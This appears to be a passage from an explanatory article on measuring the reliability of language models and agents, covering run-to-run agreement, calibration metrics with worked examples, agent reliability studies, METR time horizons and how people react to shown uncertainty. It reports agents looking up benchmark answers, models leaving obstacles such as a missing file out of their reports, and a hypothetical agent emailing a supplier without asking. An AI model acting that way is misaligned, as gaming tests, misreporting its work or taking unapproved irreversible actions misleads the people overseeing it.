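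Jourlin goes further and describes an "agreement paradox", in which strong agreement is a sign of error, but this seems overstated. On 181 hard questions, a model was right on 21% of those with high agreement, 31% of those with medium agreement and 4% of those with low agreement. The gap between 21% and 31% is only a few questions and could easily be chance. Jourlin also chose these questions because another model always failed them, which removed many of the easy questions on which high agreement goes with correct answers. On the full set of 500, agreement was a useful guide. Sending the questions with low agreement to a second model gave 55.2% correct answers, compared with 52.4% from sending the same number at random.

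Comparing whole models by their consistency is risky too. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models each answered 270 digital security questions from real users, ten times per question. Llama 4 was the most consistent, but its answers were good enough on only 47% of the questions, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5. The commercial models could search the web and reason at length, which may have made their answers both better and more varied.

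### Does a second model help?

Another model has different training and might make different mistakes. Two studies seem to disagree on how often models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

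The two figures have different denominators: the 87% covers only models that answered wrongly, while the 9.6% also includes questions that Llama got right. They can both be true if a second model often avoids the first one's mistake but tends to repeat that mistake when it does answer wrongly. In that case, agreement between two models offers some reassurance but doesn't prove the answer is correct, and disagreement is a good reason to check the contract.

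Agreement between different models can be more informative than agreement between runs of the same model. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model produced twelve candidate answers to each question. Choosing among them by agreement between different models beat choosing by self-consistency on all seven question sets, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

But a vote that includes weak models can do worse than the best model alone. On questions about Colombian law, the majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Ma and Zhang found something similar in mathematics, where having a stronger model correct a weaker model's majority answer was no better than using the stronger model alone.

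Ma and Zhang also show why choosing better among existing answers has limited benefit. When the majority of 16 runs was wrong, at least one run gave the correct answer in only 43% of cases. They therefore tried to get new answers from the same model. Asking it to reason eight more times almost never changed the result. Asking it to write eight programs, and accepting a new answer if at least six of them produced it, corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answer wrong. For the contract, the closest equivalent may be to have the model quote the clause it relies on, so that someone can read it.

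### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct. For language models, it usually comes from one of three sources.

**Token probabilities.** Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers would then usually score lower than short ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual correction, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

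$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. The score needs no extra runs, but many services don't provide the probabilities. It also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five small open models and calculated the token score for each answer twice. After the bare question, the average score was 0.15. After the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence, it was 0.73. The choice of prompt reversed which was better calibrated, the token score or the model's stated confidence, in 8 of 20 comparisons. This may be one reason why earlier studies disagree about which source is best.

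**Stated confidence.** A user can ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the replies tend to cluster on a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the five most common values made up 92% of the scores from Qwen3-32B. Averaging over the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written, instead of using only the digits it wrote, removed the clustering but ranked the answers only slightly better. Jourlin reports an extreme case in which a small model gave 0.95 for every answer after extra training on examples that included this number.

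Agreement between runs is the share of runs that give the same answer. If seven of ten runs give "yes", the score for "yes" is 0.7. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internals, but this score takes ten runs and can only change in steps of 0.1, and a wrong answer that the model gives in every run gets the highest score.

Ding compared agreement with two other scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability that the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was right. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable.

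### Three ways to test the scores

Suppose the team asks 20 contract questions with known answers. The model states a confidence of 0.9 for ten of its answers, and seven of those are correct. It states 0.6 for the other ten, and six are correct.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures whether the numbers match the results. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

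$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The gap is 0.2 for the first ten answers and zero for the others, so the ECE is 0.10. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

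At a confidence of 0.9, each correct answer adds 0.01 and each incorrect one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 4.90, and dividing by 20 gives 0.245.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. The 13 correct and 7 incorrect answers form 91 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs, the two tie in 45, and the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in 18. The AUROC is (28 + 22.5)/91, or 0.555, barely above the 0.5 expected if confidence were assigned at random.

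The table compares the model's scores with two alternatives for the same 20 answers.

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten answers, 0.6 for ten | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for ten answers, 0.6 for ten | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

Thirteen of the 20 answers are correct, so a constant confidence of 0.65 is perfectly calibrated. It also has a better Brier score than the model, although it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model's scores contain a little information, because the answers at 0.9 were right slightly more often. That lowers its Brier score by 0.0025, but the overconfidence at 0.9 raises it by 0.02. Correcting 0.9 to 0.7, as in the last row, keeps the information and removes the penalty.

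AUROC helps a team decide which answers to check first, while calibration helps it estimate how many errors to expect. A badly overconfident model can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC stays the same if every score rises by the same amount.

ECE also depends on the bins. If eight of the ten answers at 0.6 had been correct, the ECE would be 0.20 with separate bins. It would be zero with one wide bin, because the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75. Chance can also distort the ECE in small samples. Even if answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time overall, a sample of ten will have seven or fewer correct about 7% of the time.

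### Three signals for the same actions

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares confidence scores for the same actions by one model. A person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 had to find it among 24 similar ones and place it. The researchers knew the intended piece for 554 of the model's placements, and 53.4% of those were correct.

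The first score was the token probability of the chosen piece. For the second, the researchers flattened those probabilities with a temperature of 16.5, which they had fitted using the correct answers. For the third, they asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one.

| Confidence score | Average confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.973 | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
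| Token probability, flattened | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Stated belief | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |

The raw token probabilities were close to 1 for placements that were right only about half the time. Flattening the probabilities or asking the model directly for its confidence largely fixed this overconfidence. But there were no statistically significant differences between the three methods in AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct placements above incorrect ones.

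Poelitz and colleagues reasonably prefer the stated belief, which also works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. But a constant confidence of 0.534 would have had a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than any of the three. The average stated belief was close to the actual accuracy only because overconfidence on some placements cancelled out underconfidence on others. On 228 placements from the first two puzzles, where only 36% were correct, the stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5, so it was no better than chance at separating correct placements from incorrect ones.

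Two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, showed similar weaknesses. For the three models, the spread of stated beliefs predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. The models became less certain when the description was vague, but adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty hardly changed. GPT-4.1 often moved most of its belief to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the lookalikes. Something similar could happen with a contract that contains two nearly identical clauses on early exit.

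### How well calibrated are current models?

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include some, which showed that training the model on human feedback made its calibration worse.

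The data company Scale AI does publish figures for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard questions in which each model states a confidence with its answer. Scale Labs squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does. In the 20-question example, this would give 0.14 instead of 0.10. The last column of the table shows the error for an imaginary model that has the same accuracy but always states 90% confidence.

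| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 84 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 58 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 56 points |
| Most accurate entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 points | 35 points |
| Best-calibrated entry, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 points | 44 points |

Calibration errors were above 80 points when the test appeared and have fallen a great deal since. But much of the fall could have happened because models now get more questions right, even if their stated confidence hadn't changed. The most accurate entry does slightly worse than the imaginary model. The best-calibrated one is an exception, because an error of 20 points means that its average stated confidence was at most about 67%. These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence a team would see in ordinary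 work, since the exam's creators chose questions that earlier models had failed.

Training can improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the most common answer from several runs and scores it by the average confidence stated in the runs that gave it. Extra training reduced the ECE of this score from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in the training data. On other kinds of questions, it fell from 0.31 to 0.18, so the trained model was about as poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as the untrained model had been on familiar ones. A good calibration result on somebody else's test may therefore not hold for contracts. The team can check by asking for a confidence with every answer to its own test questions, but it would need far more than 20 questions.

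## How is reliability measured when an AI agent carries out a whole task?

Each run so far has ended in an answer, but an agent's run can end in a finished piece of work. For example, the contract team might give an agent access to its files and email and ask it to prepare the early exit. The agent would have to find the rules on notice, work out any fee, write the notice letter and save it for the team to sign.

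Comparing only the letters from two runs would miss differences in how the agent produced them. Both runs might end with the same correct letter, but one might cost 20 cents and the other four dollars. One might also email the letter to the supplier without asking, which the team can't undo.

### What counts as a failure

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the working conditions, and evidence. Their definition of failure covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, including unauthorized actions and privacy breaches. By this definition, the run that emailed the supplier failed even though its letter was correct. They also count a run as a success if the agent notices that it can't support a conclusion and hands the matter to a person, although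 a test that checks only the final result would score that run as a failure.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say that this definition doesn't yet work for agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet, or under what conditions it will work. Instead, they propose twelve measures of behaviour, based on what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries check. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

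| Group | Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use each kind of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take the same actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
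| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
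| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

### Consistent results, including consistent failure

For outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, $p$. The task then scores

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

| Success rate on a task | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
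|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time scores only 0.16 because two of its runs have the same outcome 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% for two coin tosses. The formula rescales this percentage so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, which turns 58% into 0.16.

Unlike pass^k, this measure deliberately gives full marks to an agent that always fails, because Rabanser and colleagues want to separate consistency from ability. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. On GAIA, a test in which agents answer questions by browsing the web and working with files, the least accurate of 15 agents got 12.9% of the tasks right and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the test. The three agents with the highest overall reliability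 had the same outcome consistency, with accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2%.

The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, some unsteady tasks look steady by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 0.7 would score 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, and one with a true success rate of 0.5 would score 0.20 instead of zero. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

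Older versions of the study used a wrong formula. According to the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all end the same way, so in effect it measured only whether all runs agreed. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

### The same steps at the same cost

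Suppose three runs of the notice-letter task take these steps:

- Run A: search, read, calculate, write
- Run B: search, calculate, read, write
- Run C: search, read, write

To compare the mix of actions, Rabanser and colleagues calculate each kind of action's share of the steps in each run. They subtract the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard distance between two sets of shares, from 1. To compare the order of actions, they use the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. They divide this number by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1.

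| Comparison | Mix of actions | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Run C's order of actions is closer to run A's than run B's is, even though run C skipped the calculation, which could make the letter wrong. These scores can show that two runs took different routes, but a person has to check whether the difference matters. Rabanser and colleagues say such differences complicate audits. They also accept that varied routes can be useful, for instance in creative work. In such cases, they suggest leaving these two measures out of the average.

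For resources, they divide the standard deviation of each quantity, such as cost or time, by its mean. They average these ratios and calculate

$$C_{\text{res}} = e^{-\text{average ratio}}$$

If two successful runs cost one dollar and three dollars, the mean is two dollars, the standard deviation is one dollar, and the score for cost is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. Only successful runs count, because a run that gives up early would cost less only because it didn't finish the task.

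### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with only the Brier measure used for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because rare events can be dangerous but barely change an average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement, so that a good score elsewhere can't make up for a drop in safety.

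Their separate safety score has a similar weakness, though. It is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

which is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and the most severe as 1. An agent with a minor violation on four tasks in 100 scores 0.99, and so does one that permanently deletes a shared archive on one task in 100. A team would have to look at the two components, and preferably at the violations themselves, to tell these agents apart.

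Measuring rare events also takes many runs. One of the study's two tests had 26 tasks, each run five times, for a total of 130 runs. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs would have about an 88% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA tasks and the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated customer. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they kept the other 26. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it, and afterwards asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to reword each task five ways and to judge violations.

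Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. This comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, since accuracy and reliability have different scales. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But several of the robustness measures were already close to 1, so the average had little room to rise, and the separate measures are more informative.

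**Consistency.** Average outcome consistency over the two tests ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if four-fifths of its tasks always ended the same way and, on each of the rest, one run in five came out differently. That is fairly steady, but an airline would still notice if one customer in five might get a different decision by asking again. On GAIA, the spread in resource use was roughly 26% to 62% of the mean, depending on the agent.

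All 15 agents scored higher for the mix of actions than for their order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. Part of this gap comes from the formulas, because changing the order of actions lowers only the order score, as runs A and B show.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Differences in temperature may also have contributed, since the reasoning models ran at their default settings and the others at zero.

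The reworded prompts imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. On GAIA, the agent with the best overall reliability kept only 77% of its accuracy, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, perhaps because fewer sequences of actions are possible there. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

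These scores could be too high or too low for a particular agent. They compare average accuracies, in which opposite changes cancel out, so an agent could score 1.00 even if rewording changed the result on many tasks. The rewordings are also not always equivalent to the original questions. In one published example, the original asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, but a rewording names Paris, which saves the agent some of the work.

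Most agents handled tool faults almost perfectly, but the test seems mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, then retried each faulty call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. Under the published procedure, only about 2% of calls would leave the agent with an error to handle.

**Confidence.** Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude models, although every agent was still overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination improved somewhat on those tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, had an average AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for telling which tasks it had failed. Nine of the 15 agents had a Brier measure below 0.75, the score an agent would get by stating 50% every time.

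**Safety.** The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks.

By late November 2026, Princeton University had not added any model newer than these 15 to the dashboard, so it has no results for models such as GPT-6 Astra. The final version fixed a problem with GAIA. Some agents had gone straight to websites that publish the test's answers, and the answers were also in a folder that agents could open. An agent that looks up the answer each time would seem accurate and consistent.

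### Would better agents make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used only two tests and ran each with a single set of surrounding software, and different software could change the results. They used an AI judge to assess safety, and the judge has its own reliability problems. Other researchers might reasonably choose different measures or weights. A temperature of zero may also make agents look steadier than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

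Rabanser and colleagues accept a more basic objection, that reliability will come with accuracy, but only when accuracy is perfect. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Until agents are always right, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If one always fails on the same tasks, a team can avoid giving it those tasks, which isn't possible when the failures change from run to run.

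The dashboard supports this reply, though mostly for the separate measures. Two agents got about 50% of the tasks right, with overall reliability scores of 0.77 and 0.80. The first had an outcome consistency of 0.67 and kept 87% of its accuracy when requests were reworded. The second was less consistent, at 0.55, but kept 96%. A team that always sends the same form might prefer the first, while one whose members type their own requests might prefer the second. Three agents with about 80% accuracy had overall scores between 0.84 and 0.86, so for them the average adds little information beyond accuracy.

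The reliability a team needs also depends on whether someone reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relates an agent's success to the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes, which is usually much shorter. METR runs the model six times on each task, most of them in software, and fits a curve that in its simplest form is

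$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers determine the curve, so we can calculate the horizons for higher success rates if we assume the curve still holds there.

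| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and METR publishes no such figures. METR (2026) says that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%, but that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. With 300 tasks, a 99% success rate means only three failures, so a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate.

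The curve may also have the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. If that holds for GPT-5, giving it shorter tasks within that range would barely raise its success rate above 80%.

The 50% horizon is an average, so a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks must therefore have been at least 0.67. Running a failed task again could help only with the third that varied.

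Horizons have grown quickly since then. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have an 80% horizon of about three hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the earlier growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is consistent with the Princeton results, because "reliability" here means finishing more long tasks, and an agent can do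 that while its confidence still predicts its failures poorly.

Any one model's time horizon is still a rough estimate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth hardly changed.

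Everyday work is also messier than the test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those for real work. The exact ratios deserve some caution because the extrapolated horizons were not METR's measurements. Still, the gap is large enough that the contract team shouldn't assume a horizon from software tests applies to its letters.

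Some tasks have no answer key. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Measuring time horizons or outcome consistency requires judging whether each run succeeded, which takes much more effort when a program can't do it.

### What an agent leaves out of its report

A person who gives an AI agent a whole task often sees only the result and the agent's summary of how it went. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

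Suppose the schedule of charges is missing from the contract team's folder. The agent writes the letter anyway and reports that the letter is ready and no fee applies. The letter might be well written, and ten runs might produce matching reports because the file is missing each time, so high agreement would not reveal the problem. The agent's confidence might not reveal it either, since that confidence comes from the same model that left the missing file out of its report.

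The record of the agent's actions is better evidence than its summary, because the record would show a failed attempt to open the schedule, or no attempt at all. An agent that stopped at that point and asked for the file would have finished less of the task, but it would have been the reliable one by Pan and colleagues' definition.

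## How do people react when they are shown variation or uncertainty?

Suppose the contract team has to report its result to a manager who took no part in the test. It could send all ten answers, write "probably yes", put "70%" next to the answer, or colour the words that had the lowest probability. Any of these might make the manager more careful without leading to a better decision.

People can follow an AI's answer when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). A display of variation or uncertainty that only makes people more doubtful reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a fall in trust is not in itself an improvement. Better evidence would be that people make more correct decisions or get better at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Most experiments have tested people working alone, and groups may react differently.

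### Several answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three AI-written passages on the question. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants could not look anything up. Afterwards they took a three-question test on the content and rated the AI's ability.

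Conflicting passages lowered ratings of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations and raised test scores by about 0.13. Both effects are small. Raw test scores were similar for consistent and conflicting passages, and the gain appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. Conflict between two passages improved the adjusted scores, but conflict among three had no significant effect. The test also measured more than understanding, because someone who read only passages about Germany could understand them perfectly and still get the main question wrong.

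The participants' changes of mind are easier to interpret. The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer, among those whose first answer differed from the one in most of the passages they saw.

| Passages | AI's main answer correct | AI's main answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

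When the passages agreed, almost everyone gave up their own answer, even when it was right. When one passage disagreed, people kept their own answers more often, but the increase was about the same whether the AI's main answer was right or wrong. On this evidence, the disagreement reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance without helping people tell which answer was correct. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so the exact percentages could be quite different with other people or questions.

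In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested a setup closer to the contract team's ten runs. Nineteen participants, nearly all graduate students, each read GPT-4's answers to one of four questions. Each participant saw a single answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. The way the answers were shown had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, workload or how human the model seemed. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

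In the interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of variation. One saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle and decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, took the differing answers as a sign that the model knew a lot. A third trusted a larger set of advice more because it always contained something they approved of, which may lead people to choose the answer they already wanted.

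Some participants also treated agreement as proof. One said they would not even check Google after getting the same main answer every time. The logic puzzle shows why that is risky. The puzzle asks which of three people has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten published replies begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family.

### Summaries of where the answers differ

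Reading ten full answers takes time, especially for people who use a screen reader and hear the text in order. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested a shorter format with 15 blind or low-vision people. Many of them already checked AI image descriptions by running the same picture through several apps.

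The researchers collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Participants got one description, a list of all nine, or a two-part summary. The first part merged the nine descriptions into one and kept the alternatives, with a count for each. In one example, a piece of furniture was a small side table in all three GPT descriptions and two of Gemini's, but a nightstand in one of Claude's. The second part listed the models' agreements and disagreements, and the details that only one model mentioned. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims.

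| | One description | List of nine | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Reports of false or unverifiable claims that were justified | 18 of 23 | 69 of 86 | 91 of 104 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The most encouraging result is in the middle row. The share of reports that were justified was 78% with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the summary. If people had merely become more suspicious, that share should have fallen. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing variations to seeing a single description.

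The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult images likely to produce disagreement. When participants had several descriptions, they gave inconsistency as the reason for about 95% of their reports, so a mistake shared by all nine descriptions would probably have gone unnoticed. With a single description, the most common reason was a lack of detail, which is a poor guide to whether the details given are correct.

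### Advice from several AIs

When several advisers agree, people may follow them because agreement looks like evidence, or because disagreeing feels uncomfortable. Psychologists call both *conformity*. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied it in *More Isn't Always Better*, with 348 participants who each made 50 predictions. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

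The advisers were decision trees rather than LLMs. Decision trees are simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes/no tests, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each prediction. Every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but the trees often disagreed about individual cases.

Three advisers worked better than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. These gains are modest given the extra reading. On the dating task, each adviser was right 70% of the time, so the typical participant with three advisers would have done slightly better by always copying one of them. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

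The next table shows what happened with three advisers when most of them disagreed with the participant's first answer.

| Task | Advisers | Changed a wrong answer when the majority was right | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agreed | 90% | 21% |
| | Two against one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | All three agreed | 54% | 42% |
| | Two against one | 31% | 75% |
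| Dating | All three agreed | 59% | 32% |
| | Two against one | 37% | 65% |

A unanimous panel led people to correct many wrong answers but also to abandon right ones. On the income task, participants gave up 79% of their correct answers when all three advisers were wrong. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, participants kept most of their correct answers but also accepted fewer corrections. As in the Nobel experiment, people responded mainly to whether the advisers agreed and could not easily tell whether the majority was right.

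Participants had some reason to rely on agreement, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. A single dissenter among five advisers reduced the pressure to follow the majority on two of the tasks. But when the panel split three to two, participants' accuracy did not improve after the advice, and on two tasks their confidence fell. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split and the amount of text confused people. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often participants followed the advice.

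Ten runs of one LLM probably share more of their mistakes than these trees did, so agreement among the runs is weaker evidence. Readers may still find "10 of 10" just as convincing.

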